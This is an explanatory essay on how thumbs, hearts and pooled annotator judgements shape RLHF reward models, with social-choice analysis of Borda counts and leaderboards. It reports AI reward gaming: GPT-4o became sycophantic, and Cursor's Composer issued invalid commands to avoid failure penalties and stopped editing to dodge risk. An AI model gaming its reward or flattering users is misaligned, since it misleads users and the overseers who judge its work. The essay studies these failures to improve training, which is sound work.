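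The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings. If the model had learned to get them by agreeing with users, that would have appeared in the test as an improvement.

Some of the hands-on testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between a few considered but vague opinions and a larger number of quick, favourable reactions from users. It went with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. The thumbs therefore influenced both the reward and the decision to release the model.

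By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller post, it also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let some volunteers try certain models early, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. The last promise is the most relevant here because it lets considered judgements, which previously had very little weight, block a launch.

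Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs and that it was too easy to over-optimise against. He rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made its chatbot flattering on purpose. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who has just described their business plan has a stake in hearing that it is good, whereas a stranger rating the same answer doesn't. Users who give thumbs or hearts are always judging answers to their own prompts, which is also why they know what they needed.

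### How a user signal tips the balance

Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on the user signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The developer trains on

total = main score + w × user signal

The candid answer gets 1.0 + 0.2w and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.9w. They are equal when 0.4 = 0.7w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.57. At that point the user signal has 36% of the total weight (0.57 out of 1.57), so it can determine which answer scores higher even though the main reward has most of the weight. The scale of the scores also matters, as it does in any mixture of reward models. Doubling every user score would lower the threshold to 0.29.

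A weight below 0.57 still encourages some flattery, because training with weight w will lower the main score by up to w points to raise the user signal by one point. At w = 0.3, an answer that softens the criticism, with a main score of 0.9 and a user signal of 0.7, totals 1.11, which beats the candid answer's 1.06.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers the system gives before this training. This can happen even if sycophantic answers score lower on average. Suppose a system gives 80 candid answers that all score 0.7 and 20 sycophantic ones, ten scoring 0.2 and ten scoring 0.9. The sycophantic answers average only 0.55, but the ten best answers are all sycophantic, so training that strongly favours the highest scores will increase sycophancy. A developer who compared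 only the averages would expect sycophancy to decrease.

### Meta's model of who gets a heart

Han and colleagues published the weights that they tried. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on an answer and choose a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts went with returning users. After controlling for a few other measures of use, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a new user's messages that got a heart went with 8% higher odds of that person still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. (This is a correlation. People who already like the chatbot may both press more hearts and come back more often.)

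Researchers at Meta trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. A tenth of the examples had hearts, a far higher share than in real traffic. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, although most of these answers simply got no reaction. The model's scores therefore reflect the tastes of the few users who press hearts, in the situations where they press them, which were often companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

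Thumbs and hearts don't compare two answers to the same question, which may make them less useful for training. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by taking a public dataset of paired comparisons and keeping only one answer from each pair, labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer in new pairs than one trained on the full pairs. The lack of paired answers is therefore a minor problem.

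The heart model could also predict users' behaviour. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to justified refusals because people seldom heart an answer that refuses their request. Removing such examples from the training data barely helped, so the team used a separate safety reward to correct for this.

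They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, which differed only in the weight on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by annotators, and 0.3 on safety.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
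| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The effect on hearts was real but small in absolute terms. Each version answered at least a million prompts, and a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The result for the lower weight is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19% and was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one user may have sent many.

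Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward model's score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. It is more useful to convert gaps in score into preference rates with the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers differ by 0.07, annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time, and if they differ by 0.25, about 56%. By that measure, the version with a weight of 0.3 was noticeably less helpful, so the paper's claim of a 28% increase in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is too generous.

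### Why the chatbot said goodbye

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The chatbot also kept ending conversations. With a weight of 0.3, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Users tend to give a heart as they leave, when the chatbot is also likely to be saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The heart model learned this association correctly, but the next step of training wrongly treated saying goodbye as a way to earn hearts. Collecting more hearts would not have removed this bias.

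The goodbyes probably contributed little to the 28% increase in hearts. "Bye" appeared in about 2 more answers per hundred than before, and if each of those answers was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone.

The heart model predicted that hearts would increase by about 18% and 33% for the two versions. The measured increases were 9.7% and 28%, within the margin of error of those predictions, which suggests that the chatbot had not fooled the heart model. The trouble was that hearts are an incomplete measure of a good answer, and predicting them more accurately would not have fixed that.

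### A failed version and four biases

A second Meta team, working on characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, became more cautious about user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. The goal was engagement, which the team measured by how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much, if they used them at all (depth). The main reward came from annotators' comparisons because the team could control the quality of those, while user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

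Version 12, from November 2024, was the clearest failure after the public launch. Breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%, although the reward model had predicted a large improvement. It scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted to the reward model's user traffic and pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably.

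They do not say that version 12 was trained on thumbs or other user signals, so its failure isn't direct evidence against those signals. But they cite it, together with four biases in the signals, as a reason to keep them out of the direct reward:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it when they get the final answer. A model of thumbs therefore prefers a long answer to a useful question.
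- **Ending bias.** Users press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT, and it is the same pattern that taught the other Meta chatbot to say goodbye.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the answer.
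- **Confounding context.** The reaction may reflect the user's mood earlier in the conversation more than the latest answer.

Some of these biases are probably more harmful than others. Suppose a reward model has learned only that romantic role-play gets more thumbs-ups. It will add the same bonus to every answer in such a conversation, and the bonus cancels out when training compares several answers to one prompt. The effect of a user's earlier mood cancels out in the same way. But the delayed-feedback and ending biases favour some answers to a prompt over others, so they change what the chatbot learns to say.

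The team decided that the reward model should prefer a new version no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%, and treated a higher figure as a warning sign. Their own results give this rule little support. Versions 11 and 14 were among the most successful, yet both exceeded the limit on user prompts, at 66.5% and 68.1%. (The paper says that all versions after the twelfth kept to the limit, but its results table gives 68.1% for version 14.) The difference between user and internal prompts seems more informative. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version after the launch, though one failure is weak evidence for a rule.

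### Ranking candidates instead of rewarding them

Nie and colleagues used two user signals to help choose training examples, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, which are ranked by their reward scores, with the user signals as additional scores. The next version of the model learns to imitate the top answer if it scores above a threshold.

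This limits the damage because the signals only affect which of an existing model's answers are chosen. Suppose 1% of answers contain an unnecessary goodbye, and the ranking always puts such an answer first. If the developer picks the best of four, 3.9% of the chosen answers will contain one. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, apart from the penalty for drifting from the original model.

The limit applies to only one round. If the next model reproduces the chosen answers exactly and the process repeats, the share rises to 15%, then 47%, then 92%. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned through repeated rounds of choosing the best of four answers, and it still picked up the habit of saying goodbye. Meta's character team also rebuilds its set of chosen answers for every version. Most of the team's protection therefore has to come from using annotators' comparisons as the main score and from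 testing between versions.

### Requiring a good answer first

Han and colleagues suggest another remedy, which they did not test: rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. The helpfulness model would give a high score to a goodbye where one makes sense, but not on every turn. This would also fix a problem in their own set-up. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so no helpfulness score counted against goodbyes on the prompts where the chatbot learned to earn hearts.

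In the business-plan example, the developer could require a main score of at least 0.8 and then pick the answer with the highest user signal. The flattering answer scores 0.6, so it fails however much users like it. A third answer, candid but kindly worded, makes the difference from adding the scores clearer:

| Answer | Main score | User signal | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 1.5 | At least 0.8 required |
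|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid and blunt | 1.0 | 0.2 | **1.02** | 1.10 | 1.30 | Passes |
| Candid and kind | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.96 | **1.20** | 1.80 | **Passes and wins** |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 1.05 | **1.95** | Fails |

If the scores are added, any of the three answers can win, depending on the weight. The constraint makes the kind answer win without the developer having to find the right weight. Doubling every user score doesn't change this result, since only the order of those scores matters.

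The developer still has to choose the threshold, and that choice has drawbacks. Improvements in the main score above 0.8 don't count, so an answer that scored 0.8 and 0.65 would beat the kind one. If no answer to a hard question reaches 0.8, the developer needs a second rule, such as picking the highest main score. The requirement also has to apply to each answer separately, because a system that only had to average 0.8 could give one candid answer at 1.0 and one flattering answer at 0.6.

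A constraint also relies heavily on the main reward model being right. If that model overrates the flattering answer by 0.2, the answer passes, and the user signal then selects it. Training would tend to find such cases. If the scores were added instead, the same error would give the flattering answer 1.25 at w = 0.5, which is also enough to win, but the answer would still lose at w = 0.1. Combining a constraint with a modest weight on the main score above the threshold would keep some of the advantages of each method.

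### Signals that take users longer to give

The strongest case for using users' reactions directly as a reward comes from programming. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer this way and can release an updated version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out that users are much harder to simulate than the computer that runs the code. Training on real users avoids the errors of simulated ones. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error.

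An edit that stays in the code is a more considered judgement than a heart, because the user has had a chance to run the code and see whether it works. Jackson and colleagues also argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, since they are trying to get something done. That argument is convincing for code that fails to run, but much less so for flattery, since users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the new GPT-4o.

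Composer found loopholes anyway. It needs to issue commands to read files or run programs, and Cursor at first discarded examples in which a command was invalid. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward could not penalise code that Composer had not written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

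OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction, like Cursor's measure of surviving edits, favors delayed signals over immediate reactions. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't describe the change. It also treats people returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People also return to a product out of habit or dependence, so a longer delay doesn't ensure that the signal measures usefulness. The delay also makes the signal harder to trace to a particular answer, which is why Han and colleagues found retention difficult to model.

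By 2026, the published approaches differed widely. Cursor used reactions as the reward itself, while Meta's character team used them only to help rank candidates. A later case at OpenAI is a warning about small side rewards of any kind, although it did not involve user signals. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and other creatures far too often, and OpenAI traced this to a reward for its optional "Nerdy" personality that accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, and that the habit spread to other modes during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as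 soon as they began testing that model in OpenAI's coding tool.

The details of a signal strongly affect how clarifying questions are rewarded. Meta's models for predicting thumbs undervalued them because users wait for the final answer before they react, while Cursor's reward overvalued them because a question carried no risk of a bad edit. Users of either product presumably want a question when their request is ambiguous and an answer when it isn't. Neither signal recorded whether the request was ambiguous, but an annotator who read the whole conversation could have judged that.

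## How pooling evaluators who disagree changes the ranking

A careful annotator could have recognised the biases in the user signals at Meta and OpenAI. But a reward model can produce a surprising ranking even when every judgement is sincere and careful, because people want different things and the model gives each output only one score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an AI system has to name a colour and five people rank the three possible answers. From best to worst, two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins a majority vote against each of the others. But a reward model fitted to these people's comparisons gives red the highest score.

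### Why red gets the highest score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a theorem that explains this. It concerns hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model as input. Hidden context can include who the judge is and how long they took, so the two rankings of colours could equally be people's quick and considered judgements.

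The theorem is that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats, summed over voters:

| | Votes against red | Votes against green | Votes against blue | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red loses narrowly to blue but beats green unanimously, and the unanimous win more than makes up for the narrow loss.

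The proof assumes unlimited judgements on pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each output any score at all. When training has reduced the loss as far as possible, the upward and downward pulls on each output's score cancel, which for the Bradley–Terry loss means that

sum of the output's predicted win rates = sum of its actual win rates

where both sums run over all the other outputs. An output with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so its predicted total is higher too. Since predicted and actual totals are equal, the scores have to follow the order of the actual totals, and these are the Borda counts divided by the number of people.

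For the five people, solving these equations gives scores of 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green.

| Pair | Actual share | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red's win rates add up to 140% in both columns, but the model predicts the wrong win rate for every pair and predicts that most people prefer red to blue. Collecting more judgements from the same people would only reduce the uncertainty in these scores.

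In their survey of voting theory applied to AI training, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the balancing condition to the mathematician Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it independently.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked the prediction by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from these five people. After ordinary RLHF, the model answered "red" almost every time. This is a clean test of the theory, but its one prompt and three one-word answers are very unlike real training data.

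### How much weight reverses the order

If green is removed, the two people still prefer red to blue and the three still prefer blue to red, but blue now wins by three votes to two. In the experiment, training without green made the model answer "blue" almost every time. Voting theorists call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

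A loss weight can have the same effect. If each of the three people who like blue has a weight of w, the weighted Borda counts are

- red: 4 + 3w
- blue: 6w
- green: 2

so blue wins once w exceeds 4/3. In a direct vote between blue and red, blue leads as soon as 3w exceeds 2, so for any w between 2/3 and 4/3 the reward model and the majority disagree. The default weight of 1 is in this range.

A third more weight is modest for reliability weighting. Under the log(p / (1 − p)) formula, an annotator who is 80% accurate gets 1.39 times the weight of one who is 73% accurate, which would be enough to make blue win.

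The frequency of each answer also acts as a weight. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for answers that appear at unequal rates, where an answer's Borda score is its chance of beating an answer drawn at random. Suppose red and blue appear equally often and green makes up a share g of the answers. Red then scores higher than blue only if g is more than 1/5. If a system learned to say "green" less often and g fell below 1/5, blue would score higher than red in new comparisons, even though no evaluator had changed their mind.

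Including several wordings of the same answer can also change the ranking. With one wording each of red and green and two equally liked wordings of blue, red still wins, but with four such wordings of blue, blue wins. Halpern and colleagues expect this problem to be common in language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers, so the ranking depends partly on how the candidates were sampled and filtered.

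The common practice of training on majority labels can change the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model fitted to these labels ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. Blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so training on majority labels reverses the order of red and blue.

### Cycles and very small weights

In the colour example it took a third more weight to reverse the order. Sometimes any extra weight is enough. Suppose three people judge answers A, B and C:

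- Ines ranks A over B over C.
- Jonas ranks B over C over A.
- Kim ranks C over A over B.

Two of the three evaluators prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. Giving each answer a single score cannot represent it, because scores that put A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Each answer has a Borda count of 3, so they tie.

Give Ines a weight of 1 + ε, where ε is any positive number. The counts become 3 + 2ε for A, 3 + ε for B and 3 for C, so the reward model reproduces Ines's ranking in full. It puts A above C even though Jonas and Kim both prefer C. (Dropping one of the three people altogether would also settle the order, as a weight of 0.)

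A small ε produces a small gap in scores. With a weight of 1.1 for Ines, each answer scores only 0.043 more than the next. But training the policy can magnify such a gap, depending on τ, the price of drifting from the starting system. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/τ). If the three answers start out equally likely, the result is:

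| Price of drifting (τ) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.02% |

Errors in estimating reliability are easily large enough to have this effect. Suppose the developer measures reliability by having each person repeat 20 comparisons. Ines gives the same answer 17 times, and Jonas and Kim each give the same answer 15 times. Converting these rates to accuracies and then to weights gives Ines 2.42 and the others 1.76 each. Three equally consistent people could easily get these results by chance. The developer would then have settled a contested question in Ines's favour while believing that the weights only corrected for noise.

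Random sampling can decide the order even without weights. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma on a cycle of this kind, ordinary RLHF converged on one colour with a probability of about 1, even though nothing in the simulated population favoured that colour.

Exact cycles among equal groups are contrived, but in real data too, the closer two outputs' Borda counts are, the less weight it takes to reverse their order. A reliability weight therefore has the most influence where people are most divided.

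### When Borda differs from average utility

A developer might want the output with the highest average utility, the economists' term for how much a person values something. A Borda count uses only the position of an output in each person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this amounts to replacing each utility with its percentile among all the utilities that the person assigns. Outputs that someone loves or hates therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

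They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If the reward model learns from comparisons, it scores answers about the grant low, even though they only slightly annoy most users and are extremely valuable to the rest.

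The majority isn't always to blame. In another of their examples, a majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair, but the Borda order is still different:

| Option | Utility | Average | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 for everybody | 2 | 0.33 |

Evaluators prefer X to both Y and Z by 60% to 40%. Y still ranks above X in the Borda count because evaluators prefer Y to Z by 90% to 10%, even though most people value Y only slightly more than Z.

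The two rankings agree if people's departures from the average are independent between outputs and have the same distribution for every output. Such disagreement behaves like ordinary noise. The condition fails for the five people and their colours because the people disagree more about blue than about red.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, half of the judges valued the option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so its average utility still equalled its number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility. Under the Borda count, option 0.9 ties with option 0.4. This result supports the theorem for a real training procedure, though again in a very simple setting.

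### What comparisons can't reveal

A better way of fitting the model would not solve this, because the votes on colours don't determine which colour has the highest average utility. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their last at 0. Red then averages 0.94 and blue 0.60. Now suppose instead that the two people who like red value green at 0.9 and blue at 0.8, while the three who like blue value red at only 0.1 and green at 0. Blue averages 0.92 and red 0.46. Both sets of utilities produce exactly the same votes. (Green can't come first in either case, since everybody prefers red to it.)

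Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons like these. Response times can supply some of the missing information if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes. Numerical ratings would supply it directly, because a least-squares fit to the ratings converges on their average. But this requires one person's 7 out of 10 to mean the same as another's.

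People who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about how strongly they feel, because they make more mistakes when the options are close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far this helps. They gave each person their own utilities between 0 and 1 and assumed that choices follow the logistic formula with rationality coefficient β. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

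(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. More reliable judges make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one output to another.

For large β, ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, twice the minimum. When the policy must also stay close to its starting point, the worst case grows exponentially with β, and it is unbounded if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. These are worst cases over every possible population, so they are a poor guide to the loss in a typical one.

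Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, found a related limit that doesn't depend on people disagreeing. They treat the questions an AI system is asked as voters, and its possible strategies for answering them as candidates. A strategy of double-checking every step may look slightly worse on many easy questions and much better on a few hard ones. Comparisons count each small loss the same as each large gain, so training can suppress the strategy.

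Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen even with unlimited, error-free comparisons and the freedom to request new ones during training. For any starting model, there are utilities for which the best achievable result is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The proof relies on the fact that the system cannot predict which strategy suits which question. A developer who knows that double-checking is valuable can tell annotators not to penalise it, but this only works for strategies somebody has already identified.

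### The case for Borda

Red is a defensible choice because it is everybody's first or second preference, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, which tends to lower the rank of polarising answers. A developer should arguably want this for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. The usual complaint is that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

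The Borda count can also be a reasonable guess at average utility when nobody knows how strongly people feel. If each person's first, second and third choices were worth 2, 1 and 0 to them, the Borda counts would equal the total utilities.

Many voting rules give points for each position in a ranking. Plurality voting, for example, gives one point for first place and none for the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only such rule that can be calculated from the share of people who prefer each output in each pair, so a developer who has only anonymous comparisons can't use the others.

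An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, accept that Borda isn't a bad rule but object that developers often adopt it without intending to. This objection seems right, since a developer who chose Borda deliberately would at least have to decide which answers belong on the ballot, and the colour example shows that this decision can determine the winner.

### Learning a distribution of scores

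Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over possible scores for each answer. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. Training adjusts these distributions so that, when a score is drawn at random for each of two answers, the chance that the first answer scores higher matches the share of people who preferred it.

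This can represent the colour example exactly. On a scale from 0 to 9, red always scores 5, green always scores 4, and blue has a 60% chance of scoring 9 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. Red then always beats green, and blue beats each of them 60% of the time, as in the real votes. The spread of blue's scores also shows that people disagree about it.

The average of these scores is still not the average utility. Blue averages 5.4 and red averages 5, but if red always scored 8 and green 7, the predicted votes would be the same and red would have the higher average.

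The main experiment used a public dataset in which annotators compared chatbot answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of comparison without labelling which was which. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained one safe answer and one harmful one.

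| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by low score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, ranked by low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

An answer's "low score" is the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below. A harmful answer to a jailbreak may score highly for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so its low score is poor. In the better version, ranking by this score cut the errors from 47 pairs to 25 but lowered accuracy by two points. Learning a distribution without ranking by the low score gave worse results than ordinary training.

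The experiment probably overstates how much the method would help with the original data. Most harmlessness comparisons in that data involved prompts written to provoke harm, so an ordinary reward model could tell from the prompt which standard applied. The researchers removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data using the opposite standard. They tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

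Choosing to rank answers by a low score gives more weight to the evaluators who object to them. In the colour example, blue's low score is 0, so blue would come last, below an answer that nobody ranks first. Letting a minority's objection outweigh the majority's approval is sensible for instructions on building a weapon, but for the tone of an answer it would give anyone with a strong dislike something close to a veto.

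### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer to change the voting rule. They recommend maximal lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for giving each answer. One lottery beats another if a randomly chosen person, shown an answer drawn from each, is more likely to prefer the first lottery's answer. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so the five people get blue whether or not green is available. In the cycle between Ines, Jonas and Kim, the lottery chooses each answer a third of the time. Raising Ines's weight to 1.1 changes the probabilities only to 35.5% for A, 29.0% for B and 35.5% for C, so her last choice gains as much as her first. Ordinary RLHF with the same weight could move almost all of the probability to A.

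Nash learning from human feedback, a family of training methods, approximates these lotteries. The system learns to give answers that people would prefer to an opponent's, rather than to maximise a fixed score. The opponent may be a copy of the system itself. With one such method, Gemma answered "blue" in both versions of the colour example and split its answers about evenly in the cycle. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning also reaches the lowest possible distortion for large β, and still does so when the policy has to stay close to its starting point.

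A small change in weights can still reverse the method's result. In the colour example, reducing the weight of the three people to just under 2/3 switches the lottery from always blue to always red. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the method gives the other 49% no influence, which Borda might have avoided. When the lottery does mix answers, each user gets one at random, even if they would have preferred another.

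Developers would also have to replace the reward model with one that predicts preferences between pairs, and train the policy against an opponent that changes during training. An and Du describe a less demanding option, a family of smooth losses that approximate majority-based rules such as Copeland. These losses keep the single score, so they cannot represent a cycle either.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

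A developer can postpone the choice of rule by training a model to predict what share of people would prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda and Copeland can both be calculated from these shares, so the developer could compare their rankings without collecting new data. The choice of rule matters only where the rankings differ, as with red and blue. Somebody then has to choose between them, whereas in ordinary training that choice would have been made without anyone noticing.

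Developers can use a distributional model to estimate how much of the variation in scores across a dataset comes from differences between answers rather than from hidden context. In the jailbreak experiment, this fraction was 0.89 under the mean-and-variance model for helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two together. A low fraction is a warning sign that something important is missing from the data, but it doesn't show what. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest reading the answers with the widest spread of scores to find out what people disagree about.

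Pooling evaluators' judgements doesn't itself produce a policy, and measuring their disagreement reliably takes several judgements of each pair of answers. It may be enough to collect these for a sample of contested prompts and rerun the ranking on that sample with slightly different weights. If the order of two answers changes when one group's weight goes from 1 to 1.1, the data don't support a strong preference for either.

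### Where the comparison with voting breaks down

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that reward modelling differs from an election, where voters can consider every candidate on a fixed list. The number of possible outputs is unlimited, each annotator sees only a few, and the annotators may not represent the people who will use the system. The aim is also different, because a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has judged.

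Some principles from voting theory therefore have no clear equivalent. For example, the requirement that an option ranked first by a majority should win assumes a single winner. Other principles need rewording. Dai and Fleisig restate the Condorcet principle so that it applies to scores and unseen outputs, and they allow preferences smaller than a chosen margin to be ignored.

The comparison is also weaker than it looks for strategic voting. Borda gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three people who like blue falsely ranked green above red, red's count would fall from 7 to 5 and blue would win with 6. But they could do this only if they knew the other votes and judged the right pairs. Dai and Fleisig think the problem is less pressing when there are very many outputs and the result is a score.

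The Borda theorem may not hold for a real network. It assumes that training can adjust each output's score separately, but a network calculates all its scores from shared parameters, so judgements of one output also change the scores of others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of features can rank two outputs in the wrong order even when every evaluator agrees on the right one. Borda never does this, which is why green can't finish above red.

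In that proof, the two outputs are almost identical and their scores differ only slightly, so the mistake would matter little on its own. Large networks are also far more flexible than a weighted sum. A developer can check how well the theorem holds in practice by having many people judge every pair among a few answers to the same prompt, then comparing the reward model's ranking with the ranking by Borda count. If the two rankings differ, the network's assumptions about which answers resemble each other are also influencing whose preferences prevail.

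## How few votes can change a leaderboard

Single judgements can also reverse a ranking, even if no group's weight changes and no option disappears. Public leaderboards of AI systems are a good place to measure this because they fit the Bradley–Terry model to votes, as reward models do, but with only one score per system. Anyone with the votes can therefore change a few and refit the ranking in seconds.

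Suppose two systems have met 10,000 times, and one leads by 5,010 wins to 4,990. Dropping 21 of the leader's wins, or 0.21% of the votes, puts it behind by 4,989 to 4,990. Giving votes less weight can also reverse the order. Halving the weight of 41 of the leader's wins would be enough, and so would lowering the weight of all its wins by 0.4%. Reliability weights can easily differ by more than 0.4%.

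### Finding the most influential votes

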